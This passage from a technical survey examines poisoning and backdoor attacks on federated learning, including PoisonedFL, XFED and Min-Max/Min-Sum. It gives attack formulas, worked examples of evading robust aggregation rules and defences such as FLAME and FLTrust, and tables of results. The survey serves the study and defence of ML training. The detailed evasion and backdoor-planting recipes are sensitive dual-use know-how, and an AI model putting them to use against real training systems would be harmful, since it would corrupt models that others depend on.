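However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of convexity. The logistic regression trained for 500 rounds and the network for 2,000. The network also has more capacity, with hundreds of thousands of parameters compared with 7,850. The calculated shifts of 0.42 and 0.30 agree with the results for the logistic regression, where the trimmed mean did worse than the median, but in the network the median did worse. Something other than the size of the shift in one round must account for this reversal, possibly the shape of the loss, the number of rounds or the way honest updates scatter.

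The experiment also leaves open whether non-convexity makes the damage permanent, because Fang and colleagues attacked in every round until training ended.

The convergence rates of Yin and colleagues do not cover this experiment, because they assume that all clients draw data from the same distribution. Heterogeneity made the attack stronger. As Fang and colleagues gave clients more unequal shares of the digits, errors under the trimmed mean and the median rose for both models, although they also rose without an attack. Under Krum the errors fluctuated with no clear trend. Longer local training lowered the error of logistic regression under the median, which Fang and colleagues attribute to clients' models becoming more alike, but the attack still increased the error by more than 30% when each client took ten local steps.

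The damage varied widely on other datasets. Under the trimmed mean, the full-knowledge attack raised the error of a 20-layer network that classified images of colorectal tissue from 17% to 69%. On a breast cancer dataset with only 30 features, a network's error rose from 2% to 15%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the number of input dimensions may matter, although these tasks differ in many other ways. When used against Bulyan, the updates crafted for Krum raised the error of the logistic regression from 14% to 38%.

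An attacker who could only poison data did far less damage. Fang and colleagues tested an attack that optimises poisoned training examples on a 6,000-image version of MNIST. Knowing all the clients' data, they took ten days on a GPU to create 240 examples. These raised the error of a centrally trained logistic regression from 10% to 16%, but added at most two percentage points under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In the same setting, full-knowledge model poisoning raised Krum's error from 23% to 89%.

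When Fang and colleagues attacked every round, the training error still fell until convergence, so there was no sudden rise to alert the server that it should return to an earlier model. Even when they let the server keep the model with the lowest test error from any round, the network's error under the full-knowledge attack was 70% with Krum, 18% with the trimmed mean and 32% with the median.

### Filtering updates by their effect on validation data

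Fang and colleagues tried two filters against their own attack. Both assume the server has a small validation set and knows an upper bound on f. For each client, the server computes the aggregate once with that client's update and once without it, then compares the two resulting models on the validation data. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) removes the f updates that increase the error rate most. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) does the same with the loss. A combined filter removes every update that either would remove. The server then applies the robust rule to the remaining updates.

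The tests used only the logistic regression, 100 validation images and an attacker with partial knowledge. The table shows test errors in per cent. The attacker crafted its updates against Krum in the first row and against the trimmed mean in the other two.

| Rule | No attack | Attack, no filter | ERR | LFR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
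| Median | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 | 14 |

LFR stopped the attack on the trimmed mean and the median but not the one on Krum. A likely reason is that the hostile updates against Krum are almost identical. If the server leaves one out, Krum can select another, so the loss hardly changes and no single hostile client appears responsible for the damage. ERR also measures error too coarsely to detect the effect of most single updates, because with 100 images the error rate changes only in steps of one percentage point. It can remove honest clients too, which may be why it made the median worse.

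### Min-Max and Min-Sum

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed attacks that need no knowledge of the server's rule. All hostile clients send the same vector

$$m=\bar u+\gamma p,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows, p is a harmful direction and γ is the distance to go in that direction. The attacker fixes p and searches for the largest γ that keeps m close enough to the honest updates.

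The two attacks define "close enough" differently. In Min-Max, m may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\|m-u_i\|\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\|u_i-u_j\|.$$

In Min-Sum, the sum of squared distances from m to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update:

$$\sum_i\|m-u_i\|^2\;\le\;\max_i\sum_j\|u_i-u_j\|^2.$$

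Both sides of the Min-Sum condition contain the total squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Subtracting this term leaves the requirement that m be no farther from the mean than the most distant honest update.

The five honest updates from the earlier seven-client example, (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 3), have the average (2.4, 3.0). The most distant pair, (1, 3) and (4, 3), are 3 apart, so if p points from the average towards the origin, Min-Max allows the attacker to move 1.73 in that direction, to (1.32, 1.65). Min-Sum allows a move of only 1.6, to (1.40, 1.75), because the honest update farthest from the average, (4, 3), is 1.6 away from it. With two hostile clients, Krum would select either vector.

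The damage depended on the direction p. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried the reversed honest average, the reversed signs of that average, and the negative standard deviations of the parameters. Against Krum on MNIST, the reversed average made the model 4.7 percentage points more accurate, while the reversed signs reduced its accuracy by 24.1 points. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the negative standard deviations worked best. The attacker can choose a direction by simulating a small federation with its own clients' data, because the direction that did the most damage in simulation also did the most damage in the real training.

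If the attacker knows the rule, it can simulate that rule instead of using the distance condition. For Krum, it looks for the largest γ at which Krum still selects m. It keeps refining γ after finding a value that works, whereas Fang and colleagues stop at the first λ that works. For the trimmed mean and the median, it looks for the γ that moves the aggregate farthest from the honest average.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the attacks by training AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them hostile. The table gives the accuracy without an attack, in per cent, and then how many percentage points each attack removed when the attacker saw all honest updates. Only the directed deviation and tailored attacks use knowledge of the aggregation rule.

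| Rule | No attack | Directed deviation | Tailored to the rule | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Min-Max and Min-Sum removed more accuracy than ALIE under all five rules, probably in part because they used larger shifts. With independent noise in many dimensions, both distance conditions allow a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr calculated ALIE's shift, z standard deviations, from the numbers of honest and hostile clients. For 50 clients, ten of them hostile, the two versions of the formula give only 0.25 and 0.47. Baruch and colleagues had used z = 1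 on CIFAR-10, so the comparison tests a weaker form of their attack. On a dataset of shopping records, this weaker form raised Krum's accuracy by about 16 points, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to a regularising effect of the small noise.

Hiding the honest updates from the attacker gave most aggregation rules little protection. On the same network, Min-Max still cut accuracy by 38.7 points under the trimmed mean, and Min-Sum still cut it by 41.1 points under Bulyan. The attacker's knowledge mattered more against Krum in some settings, because Krum selects a hostile update only if the attacker crafts it precisely.

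The paper also claims that the filters of Fang and colleagues are fundamentally broken. If all hostile clients send an enormous vector, the robust rule inside the filter discards these vectors, so the aggregate hardly changes when the server leaves out any one update. Honest and hostile updates therefore receive almost the same score, and some hostile ones pass. On MNIST this reduced accuracy from 96% to 12%. But the argument seems to hold only if the server averages the updates that pass. Fang and colleagues applied the robust rule again to those updates, and a trimmed mean would still remove most of the enormous values.

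### What the MNIST results suggest about heterogeneity

The attack of Fang and colleagues did much less harm to MNIST networks when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested it than in the original paper. Fang and colleagues found that an attacker with full knowledge and 20 of 100 clients added 17 points of error under the trimmed mean and 26 under the median. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found losses of 1.8 and 1.7 points. Both studies used non-convex networks and the same share of hostile clients, but in the second study all clients drew their data from the same distribution.

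Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the attack's earlier success to the artificially uneven data. The network designs and training methods also differed, so the comparison between the papers is not conclusive. But when they varied only how uneven the data was, on MNIST and on the shopping records, all the attacks became more effective as clients' data differed more.

The same vulnerability appeared on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each of 3,400 writers is a client. The data are naturally uneven because people write differently and contribute different numbers of characters. Min-Max reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.1% under Multi-Krum and by 29.7 points under the trimmed mean. Accuracy under Krum fell by only 0.1 points, because the most distant honest clients were so far apart that Min-Max placed its vector where Krum could easily reject it. The attack tailored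 to Krum reduced accuracy by 30 points.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr nevertheless blame non-convexity. They write that under all their attacks the global model converges to a suboptimal local optimum, and that convergence guarantees are meaningless for non-convex training because so many such optima exist. The guarantees indeed do not exclude a poor local minimum, but the experiments do not establish that the attacked models had reached one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained no convex model for comparison, and low accuracy could also result from a bias that the attacker renews in every round. The logistic regression of Fang and colleagues ended with a high error even though it had no poor local minimum.

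### How far the results generalise

All three studies used models that are small by current standards. The largest were AlexNet and VGG11, both convolutional networks, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. One reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues objected to the small datasets and the single fixed set-up. Another noted that the paper did not specify whether the 12 hostile clients had access only to their own data, as its claim of a limited-knowledge attack requires.

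The main experiments used a high share of hostile clients, 20% to 24%. In Fang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, their attacks became effective at around 10% to 15%. Krum can fail well below that share, as it did on CIFAR-10, where Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack reduced it to random guessing with 5% hostile clients. Even 5% is a large number of devices in a system with millions of phones.

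Most of the experiments also let every client take part in every round. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had the server sample ten of the 50 clients per round, the tailored attack on AlexNet lowered accuracy by 14.0 points under the trimmed mean instead of 45.8. Under Krum it still lowered accuracy by 34.0 points. Sampling leaves few or no hostile clients in some rounds, when honest training can repair part of the damage.

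Small differences between attacks in these papers mean little. Baruch and colleagues do not report repeated runs, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr average only three. In their results for Multi-Krum on AlexNet, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 27.8 points when the attacker saw all honest updates and by 31.7 when it did not. An attacker would not be expected to do better with less information, and they attribute the difference to random variation between runs. Fang and colleagues ran 50 trials, so their results are much more reliable against such variation. Falls of 30 or 40 points are too large for it to explain.

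*PoisonedFL* (2024) raises a different limitation, which is that these attacks coordinate the hostile clients within a round without trying to keep the attack consistent from one round to the next. This applies most clearly to the attack of Fang and colleagues, which reverses its push on a parameter whenever honest training changes that parameter's direction, whereas ALIE as first published shifts every parameter upwards in every round.

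## Experiments with attacks that persist across rounds or need little knowledge

The attack of Fang and colleagues undoes part of its own damage whenever it reverses its push on a parameter. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measures how often this happened while a digit classifier was trained on MNIST under the trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five honest ones. For about the first 1,000 rounds, the malicious update changed sign from one round to the next for around 10% of parameters, and the model's error was high. In the last 1,500 rounds or so, it changed sign for more than 40% of parameters, and the model became accurate despite the attack.

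These reversals reduce how far an attack can move a parameter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an attack moves a parameter by one unit per round and reverses direction with probability p each time. After T rounds, the parameter is typically about √(T(1 − p)/p) units from where it started. Over 1,500 rounds, that is 116 units for p = 0.1 and 47 for p = 0.4. An attack that never reverses would move the parameter 1,500 units if nothing opposed it.

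Malicious updates can change sign between rounds even when the attack has a fixed target. In MPAF, which Cao and Gong published in 2022, fake clients pull the global model towards the same random model in every round. Xie and colleagues found that more than 35% of the signs in MPAF's updates changed each round, probably because a parameter that overshoots its target is then pulled back.

### PoisonedFL

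Xie and colleagues designed PoisonedFL to keep one direction throughout training. Before the attack starts, the attacker draws +1 or −1 at random for each of the d parameters, which gives a sign vector s. In round t, every fake client sends

$$m_t=k_t\odot s,$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and $k_t$ has no negative entries. The attacker always pushes a given parameter the same way and varies only the size of the push. A random direction is enough because a trained network that moves far along one ends up guessing.

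The attacker also has to choose $k_t$ so that the server does not reject the update, although it sees only the global models. The difference between the last two global models, g, is the previous round's aggregate. The attacker rescales its own previous update m to the length of g, subtracts it from g, and treats the remainder as an estimate of what the honest clients sent:

$$r=g-\frac{\|g\|}{\|m\|}\,m,\qquad k_t=c\,\|g\|\,\frac{|r|}{\|r\|}.$$

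For example, suppose the last aggregate was (0.6, 0.8) and the fake clients had sent (8, −6). Rescaled to length 1, their update is (0.8, −0.6), and subtracting it from the aggregate leaves (−0.2, 1.4). The attacker concludes that honest clients are changing the second parameter seven times as much as the first. With c = 8, the attacker next sends (1.1, −7.9).

The factor c starts at 8. The attacker checks whether the global model has moved in the direction of s over the last 50 rounds. If the server had rejected all the fake updates, each parameter would agree with s with probability one half. When the agreement is not significant at the 1% level, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5. In a model with a million parameters, 50.12% agreement is enough to pass this test, so it can detect very small effects.

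The attacker only needs to register fake clients, such as phones simulated on a laptop, and does not need to know the aggregation rule, the honest updates or any training data. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that registering fake clients is much harder when the clients are verified institutions such as banks or hospitals.

Their main experiments used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, so 17% of all clients were hostile. The server sampled a tenth of the clients in each round. Besides the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, they tested five newer defences:

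- Norm bounding limits the length of every update before averaging.
- FLTrust weights updates by their similarity to one that the server computes on a small clean dataset.
- FLAME removes updates that point in unusual directions.
- FLCert trains ten models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote.
- FLDetector removes clients whose updates do not fit their own history.

The table shows test error in per cent for small convolutional networks, where random guessing gives 90%. "Earlier" is the highest error that any of seven earlier attacks caused. In five of these, the attacker had access to every honest update.

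| Defence | MNIST, no attack | Earlier | PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10, no attack | Earlier | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 9 | 86 | 34 | 61 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 11 | 89 | 35 | 68 | 90 |
| Multi-Krum | 2 | 7 | 75 | 35 | 45 | 90 |
| Norm bounding | 2 | 31 | 90 | 35 | 90 | 90 |
| FLTrust | 3 | 13 | 89 | 35 | 47 | 89 |
| FLAME | 3 | 4 | 89 | 38 | 43 | 80 |
| FLCert | 3 | 6 | 88 | 38 | 62 | 90 |
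| FLDetector | 5 | 100 | 90 | 34 | 90 | 90 |

Across five datasets, PoisonedFL raised the error under every defence. The smallest increase was 16 percentage points, from 12% to 28%, under FLAME on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. On CIFAR-10, one fake client for every 20 honest ones was enough to break all the defences except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced models' accuracy to chance even when all clients drew data from the same distribution, a setting that weakened the earlier attacks. Under the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, a scaling factor of 100,000 did about as much damage as carefully chosen magnitudes did. It did much less under Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which can reject whole updates.

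### Why a constant push does so much damage

Rounds in these experiments had an average of 120 honest and 24 fake clients. If the honest values for a parameter are normally distributed and the fake values all lie above them, the trimmed mean is 0.35 standard deviations above the honest mean. PoisonedFL produces this bias with the same sign in every round.

However, consistency cannot be the whole explanation, because ALIE also pushes every parameter in a constant direction. The 2025 supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* specifies that hostile clients in the ALIE tests sent the honest mean plus 0.74 standard deviations. Under the trimmed mean, this gives a bias of about 0.19 standard deviations per round, roughly half that of PoisonedFL. Yet ALIE raised the error on MNIST only from 2.1% to 2.8%, while PoisonedFL raised it to 89%. Honest gradients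 may have been strong enough to counteract the smaller bias but not the larger one.

The shape of the loss determines how strongly honest gradients can resist. On a strongly convex loss, they grow until they balance a constant push, but some convex losses lack this protection. Take a logistic regression with one parameter w, a constant input of 1 and two equally common labels. Its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}-\frac12,$$

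which is always smaller than ½ in size. A constant push of 0.6 would move w without limit, and the loss would keep growing. In a neural network the honest gradient can also be bounded or vanish, and Xie and colleagues observed that the attacked models ended up very far from where they started. A runaway of this kind requires a loss that is not strongly convex, but the loss does not have to be non-convex.

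Defences that reject whole updates failed because they let too many hostile ones through. In the tests on Purchase, 32% of the hostile updates passed Multi-Krum and 44% passed FLAME. FLTrust gave hostile clients about the same average weight as honest ones. FLDetector looks for clients that are inconsistent over time, but PoisonedFL's fake clients are unusually consistent.

Xie and colleagues then tried to detect this consistency. One filter accurately identified the fake clients by counting how often the signs in each client's updates changed between rounds. The attacker could evade it by reversing about 8% of the signs at random in every round and giving those parameters values close to zero. A second filter looked for clients that sent nearly identical updates, but the attacker could defeat it by adding random noise to each fake update.

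The first evasion might not work against SafeguardSGD, which sums each client's gradients over many rounds, because tiny reversed values barely change the sum. Xie and colleagues did not test that defence. SafeguardSGD assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution, but PoisonedFL also works in that setting, so the test would be informative.

### XFED

Fake clients do not work if the server can verify devices. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers genuine devices that malware has taken over. It calls an attack non-collusive if the devices exchange no information with each other or with a command server when they create their updates. The malware gives every device the same code and goal, but each device works only from its own data and the global models it receives. PoisonedFL nearly meets this definition too, because each device could compute the same hostile update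 from the global models if the malware contained the vector s.

In the stronger of XFED's two versions, a device first trains honestly, obtains a local model φ and sends

$$\varphi-\mu\,\frac{\varphi}{\|\varphi\|}.$$

Mouri and colleagues describe this as pushing the global model backwards until it unlearns. But they define φ as the whole local model rather than the change from the previous round, so the formula shrinks every parameter towards zero. This would explain why the devices do not need to coordinate. They all start the round from the same global model, so their local models point in nearly the same direction. That direction also changes little between rounds, which would make XFED a persistent attack like PoisonedFL.

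The step length μ should be about as large as the normal variation among honest clients. A device cannot see the other clients' updates, so it uses the changes in the global model over the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it adds the median change to four times the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the changes from their median). The length of the vector of these sums is μ. For example, if a parameter's changes were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.20, the median is 0.03 and the deviation is 0.01, so the sum is 0.03 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.07, and the unusual value of 0.20 does not affect it.

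The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with this version of the attack when 20% of clients were hostile and all clients took part in every round. The MNIST model was a fully connected network with 100 clients, and the CIFAR-10 model was AlexNet with 50 clients. The third dataset contains motion-sensor readings from the phones of 30 people, each treated as one client. Its model was logistic regression. Clipped clustering limits the length of updates, divides them into two groups and averages the larger group. SignGuard groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative entries.

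| Rule | MNIST, network | CIFAR-10, network | Motion data, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95 → 14 | 87 → 10 | 97 → 37 |
| Median | 95 → 82 | 82 → 56 | 94 → 82 |
| Trimmed mean | 95 → 80 | 80 → 29 | 97 → 81 |
| Multi-Krum | 95 → 82 | 82 → 60 | 96 → 86 |
| Clipped clustering | 94 → 14 | 81 → 18 | 97 → 53 |
| SignGuard | 95 → 14 | 84 → 55 | 97 → 53 |
| FLAME | 93 → 14 | 84 → 17 | 95 → 39 |
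| FLTrust | 95 → 88 | 80 → 71 | 96 → 94 |

On MNIST, clipped clustering, SignGuard and FLAME did no better than the plain average. They remove outliers and then average the rest, so they offer little protection against updates that are not outliers. The older rules kept much more accuracy, and FLTrust kept the most.

The logistic regression shows a similar pattern, although its loss function is convex. The trimmed mean dropped about 16 points with logistic regression and 15 points with the MNIST network. It dropped 51 points on CIFAR-10, but that experiment differed in dataset, model size and number of clients, so the larger drop is not evidence that non-convexity had an effect. The damage did not require heterogeneous data either, since the clients in both image experiments drew data from the same distribution.

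All the results for XFED come from its designers' tests, and their comparison with earlier attacks needs an independent check. Min-Max, ALIE and the attack of Fang and colleagues have identical results, to two decimal places, on two different Fashion-MNIST networks under both the median and Multi-Krum. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such matches. XFED was also not always the strongest attack. Under the median on CIFAR-10, it removed 26 points, while PoisonedFL removed 38.

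### A second group's tests of PoisonedFL

Mouri and colleagues also ran PoisonedFL, which partly checks the original results. Both groups trained fully connected networks on Purchase. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with an attack. A PoisonedFL attacker knows only the global models, while an XFED device also has its own training data.

| Attack and testers | Clients | Hostile share | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FLTrust |
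|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues | 1,440 | 17% | 83 → 30 | 92 → 46 | 89 → 26 | 88 → 72 | 79 → 33 |
| PoisonedFL, Mouri and colleagues | 10,000 | 20% | 72 → 29 | 74 → 12 | 75 → 33 | 74 → 70 | 74 → 71 |
| PoisonedFL, Mouri and colleagues | 100 | 20% | 72 → 36 | 74 → 31 | 75 → 70 | 74 → 70 | 74 → 71 |
| XFED, Mouri and colleagues | 10,000 | 20% | 72 → 28 | 74 → 13 | 75 → 35 | 74 → 3 | 74 → 71 |
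| XFED, Mouri and colleagues | 100 | 20% | 72 → 36 | 74 → 30 | 75 → 57 | 74 → 21 | 74 → 65 |

With 10,000 clients, Mouri and colleagues confirmed that PoisonedFL severely damages models trained under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, but they did not confirm this for FLTrust. One possible reason is that the attack needs time to accumulate, and they ran 500 rounds on Purchase, while the supplement gives 6,000 to 10,000 rounds for the image datasets. They attribute the weaker results with few clients to PoisonedFL's sensitivity to its settings.

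Multi-Krum resisted PoisonedFL with 100 clients but not with 10,000, even though each round in both cases involved 100 clients, of which about 20 were hostile. In the larger federation, the server sampled the clients at random, so more than 20 were hostile in about 44% of rounds. Each client probably also had much less data. If Mouri and colleagues divided the same training set among all 10,000 clients, each had about 16 examples instead of nearly 1,600, which made the honest clients' updates much noisier. Either difference would help hostile updates get through Multi-Krum's filter.

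### Searching for the limit of newer defences

PoisonedFL adjusts its magnitude without knowing the defence. An attacker who does know it can search directly for the most harmful update that will pass, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did for the older rules. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, extend this search to newer defences. For most of them, the attacker starts with a poisoned gradient p and a harmless reference gradient b and sends a mixture

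$$p+\gamma\,(b-p).$$

The mixture equals the original poison at γ = 0 and the harmless reference b at γ = 1. The attacker looks for a γ that keeps the mixture just within the defence's limit. If it cannot see honest gradients, it computes b from its own clients' clean data.

Against FLAME, the attacker first shortens the poisoned gradient to meet a length limit, then rotates it towards b until its angle to the honest gradients is no larger than the largest angle between two honest ones. In MDAM, clients send momentum and the server averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. The attacker moves its updates towards b until the server includes them in that group.

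Yang and colleagues' attacks on FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector plant backdoors, while their attack on centred clipping lowers overall accuracy. The backdoor attacks succeeded, but an untargeted attack they based on the earlier method of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr failed completely against the first three defences. A defence can therefore protect accuracy and still admit a backdoor. These results also come from the attack designers' own tests.

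### Aiming at the most sensitive parameters

Euclidean distance treats equal-sized changes to any parameter the same, but a network's output depends much more on some parameters than on others. For instance, the CIFAR-10 network in the PoisonedFL experiments has more than a million parameters, but only 896 are in the first convolutional layer. Every later layer depends on that layer's output, yet an attack on only that layer changes less than 0.1% of the values in an update.

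In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) propose a hybrid attack. They use a network-pruning method, which normally identifies parameters a network can do without, to find the parameters most sensitive to disturbance. One part of the attack makes targeted changes to these sensitive parameters, and the other adds small perturbations that accumulate over many rounds. They combine the two parts to evade both defences that measure distances between whole updates and defences that examine each parameter separately.

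Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates have unit noise in each. An attacker who shifts 1,000 sensitive parameters by five standard deviations adds 25,000 to the typical squared distance of two million between two updates, so the distance grows by only 0.6%. Spreading the same squared length over all parameters would move each by only 0.16 standard deviations. A statistic over the whole update cannot distinguish the two attacks, although the first may do far more harm. The median of each sensitive parameter would still limit the large shifts, so the attack also needs its slow component.

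Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack on clients that send momentum, which reduces noise and makes malicious updates harder to disguise. They report that it lowered test accuracy by up to 55% when clients' data came from the same distribution and could make training diverge when the distributions differed. The attacker in the main tests could predict honest gradients accurately, but attacks that used only the hostile clients' own gradients were about as strong. As with XFED, these results come only from the designers' own tests.

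Convex losses can also be more sensitive to some parameters than to others. On the convex loss 500x² + 0.5y², moving x by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 5, while moving y by the same amount raises it by 0.005. Neural networks have many such differences because of their layers, but whole-update distances would still have this weakness in a convex model whose parameters differed as much in sensitivity.

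The attack in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues) adapts its perturbation to the boundary of the region that a defence trusts. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes FedIMP, an attack that alters only the parameters with the most influence on the model. It also considers hostile clients that send honest updates in some rounds to gain the server's trust. These clients exploit the memory that a server needs to overcome the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues. They also make the number of hostile updates change from round to round.

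## Experiments with targeted attacks and backdoors

The honest clients' gradients constantly counteract an untargeted attack, because the damage raises those clients' loss. A targeted attacker, like the honest clients, wants the model to work well on nearly every input. Their goals differ only on the few inputs for which the attacker wants a wrong answer, and the honest clients may have no examples of those.

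### Why the convergence proofs do not cover backdoors

The proofs bound the gradient or the loss on honest clients' data, and a backdoor can leave both unchanged. Suppose a spam filter learns a weight for each word by logistic regression, so its loss is convex. If no honest client has received a message containing the made-up word "xylorin", the honest loss does not depend on that word's weight, and its gradient with respect to that weight is always zero. An attacker who sets the weight so that any message with "xylorin" passes as legitimate therefore leaves every bound on the honest gradient and the honest loss satisfied.

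The backdoor in this example requires a direction in which the honest loss is flat, not a second local minimum. A strongly convex loss has no flat directions. If the filter's training loss also penalised large weights, honest clients' updates would pull the weight of "xylorin" back towards zero.

The median would protect this filter completely, since all honest clients send a change of zero for the unused word and a hostile minority cannot move the median away from zero. Neural networks are harder to protect because the parameters that respond to a trigger also process ordinary inputs. Honest updates to those parameters vary from client to client, so attackers can send hostile values that fall within the range of honest ones.

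### One hostile client among ten

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested what a single hostile client can achieve. Ten clients with data from the same distribution trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. The hostile client tried to make the model label one image of a sandal as a sneaker.

Under plain averaging, the client trained on the sandal with the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten, a step called boosting, to cancel the server's division by ten. After three rounds, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still had good accuracy on other images. Without boosting, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in the client's training data had no effect.

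A server that inspects updates could detect the boosted one. Bhagoji and colleagues consider two checks. The server can apply one client's update alone and see whether validation accuracy falls far below that of a model built from the other updates, and it can compare the distances between updates. The boosted update failed the accuracy check, with a tolerance of 10%, in every round. To pass both checks, the client can choose its update δ to minimise

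$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}}(\delta)+L_{\text{train}}(\delta)+\rho\,\|\delta-\bar\delta_{\text{prev}}\|.$$

The first term is the loss on the mislabelled sandal, boosted by λ = 10. The second is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the update accurate. The third keeps the update close to the other clients' average update from the previous round. Bhagoji and colleagues include the third term because several local minima can have similar losses, so a low training loss does not ensure that the attacker's parameters resemble those of honest clients. With this objective, the update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

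Alternating minimisation pursues the two aims in separate steps. The client trains on the sandal and boosts that change, then reduces the training loss and the distance, taking ten of these steps for every step on the sandal. The resulting updates passed both checks in almost every round. The backdoor took a little longer to appear. In the third round, the model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.34, compared with 0.93 under simple boosting. It was 0.89 when the attacker also estimated the other clients' contribution from the previous round.

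Krum selected the alternating-minimisation update, which was boosted by a factor of only 2, in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model misclassified the sandal. Bhagoji and colleagues report good accuracy on other images, but the run lasted the maximum number of rounds, which suggests that accuracy never reached the 91% at which training would have stopped. Krum selected the simple-boosting update more often, in 34 of 40 rounds, but that attack ruined the model's overall accuracy.

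Under the coordinate-wise median, by contrast, alternating minimisation failed, while the simple attack without boosting made the model assign the wrong label a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds.

One client in ten can steer a median by shifting many parameters slightly, each in a direction it chooses. If nine honest values for a parameter are normally distributed and the tenth is extreme, the median moves by only 0.14 standard deviations. But suppose a million parameters affect the sandal's score equally. The chosen shifts then add up to about 140,000 standard deviations, while the noise left in the median adds up to about 400 because its signs are random. The attack did not use extreme values, so its shifts were smaller than this, but it had a large margin.

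Both rules are meant to tolerate far more hostile clients than this, and the data were not heterogeneous. Bhagoji and colleagues say the rules failed because they are designed to stop an attacker from preventing convergence, whereas this attacker wants the model to converge. They add that neural networks generally violate the conditions on the loss that the rules' guarantees require. They tested only neural networks, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

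### A backdoor inside the noise

Baruch and colleagues turned their untargeted attack, which hides a shift in the spread of honest updates, into a backdoor attack. The hostile clients train a model on the backdoor while minimising

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac{w_k-\mu_k}{z\,\sigma_k}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are again the estimated mean and standard deviation for parameter k. The penalty is small while a parameter stays within z standard deviations of the mean and grows quickly outside that range. Finally, the attacker moves any parameter that is still outside to the edge of the range, and all hostile clients send the result.

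In the main test, 12 of 51 clients were hostile, z and α were both 0.2, and all clients drew data from the same distribution. The trigger, a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner, was meant to make the network assign any image to class 0. The table gives percentages and the shift that each rule should pass on if honest values are normally distributed and hostile values lie 0.2 standard deviations from the honest mean.

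| Rule | Calculated shift, in standard deviations | Trigger works, MNIST | Trigger works, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 | 36.9 | 7.3 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 100 | 80.7 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 0.20 | 100 | 95.1 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 0.20 | 99.9 | 84.3 | 51.9 |

Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6% accuracy. Plain averaging resisted the backdoor on this dataset, since about one image in ten belongs to class 0 anyway.

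The calculated shifts explain why the robust rules did so much worse. Averaging dilutes the hostile shift among all clients, as in the untargeted attack, while the robust rules pass on most or all of it if they select the hostile updates. With z this small, the hostile value is the median, since about 23 of the 39 honest values lie below it and 16 above.

The order reverses with other settings, so which rule looks safest depends on the size of the shift the attacker chose. In another MNIST test, with z = 1 and α = 0.5, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images under the plain average, while accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%. The robust rules lost more accuracy on normal images. By the same calculation, averaging now moves each parameter by 12/51 (0.24) of a standard deviation, which is slightly more than the shift under the robust rules in the main test and is evidently enough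 to plant the backdoor.

A backdoor for a single image works with an even smaller perturbation. Baruch and colleagues report that with z = 0.2, the network gave the chosen image the attacker's label more than 95% of the time. Their tests included the plain average. Accuracy on MNIST fell by less than one percentage point under every aggregation rule.

### Replacing the whole model

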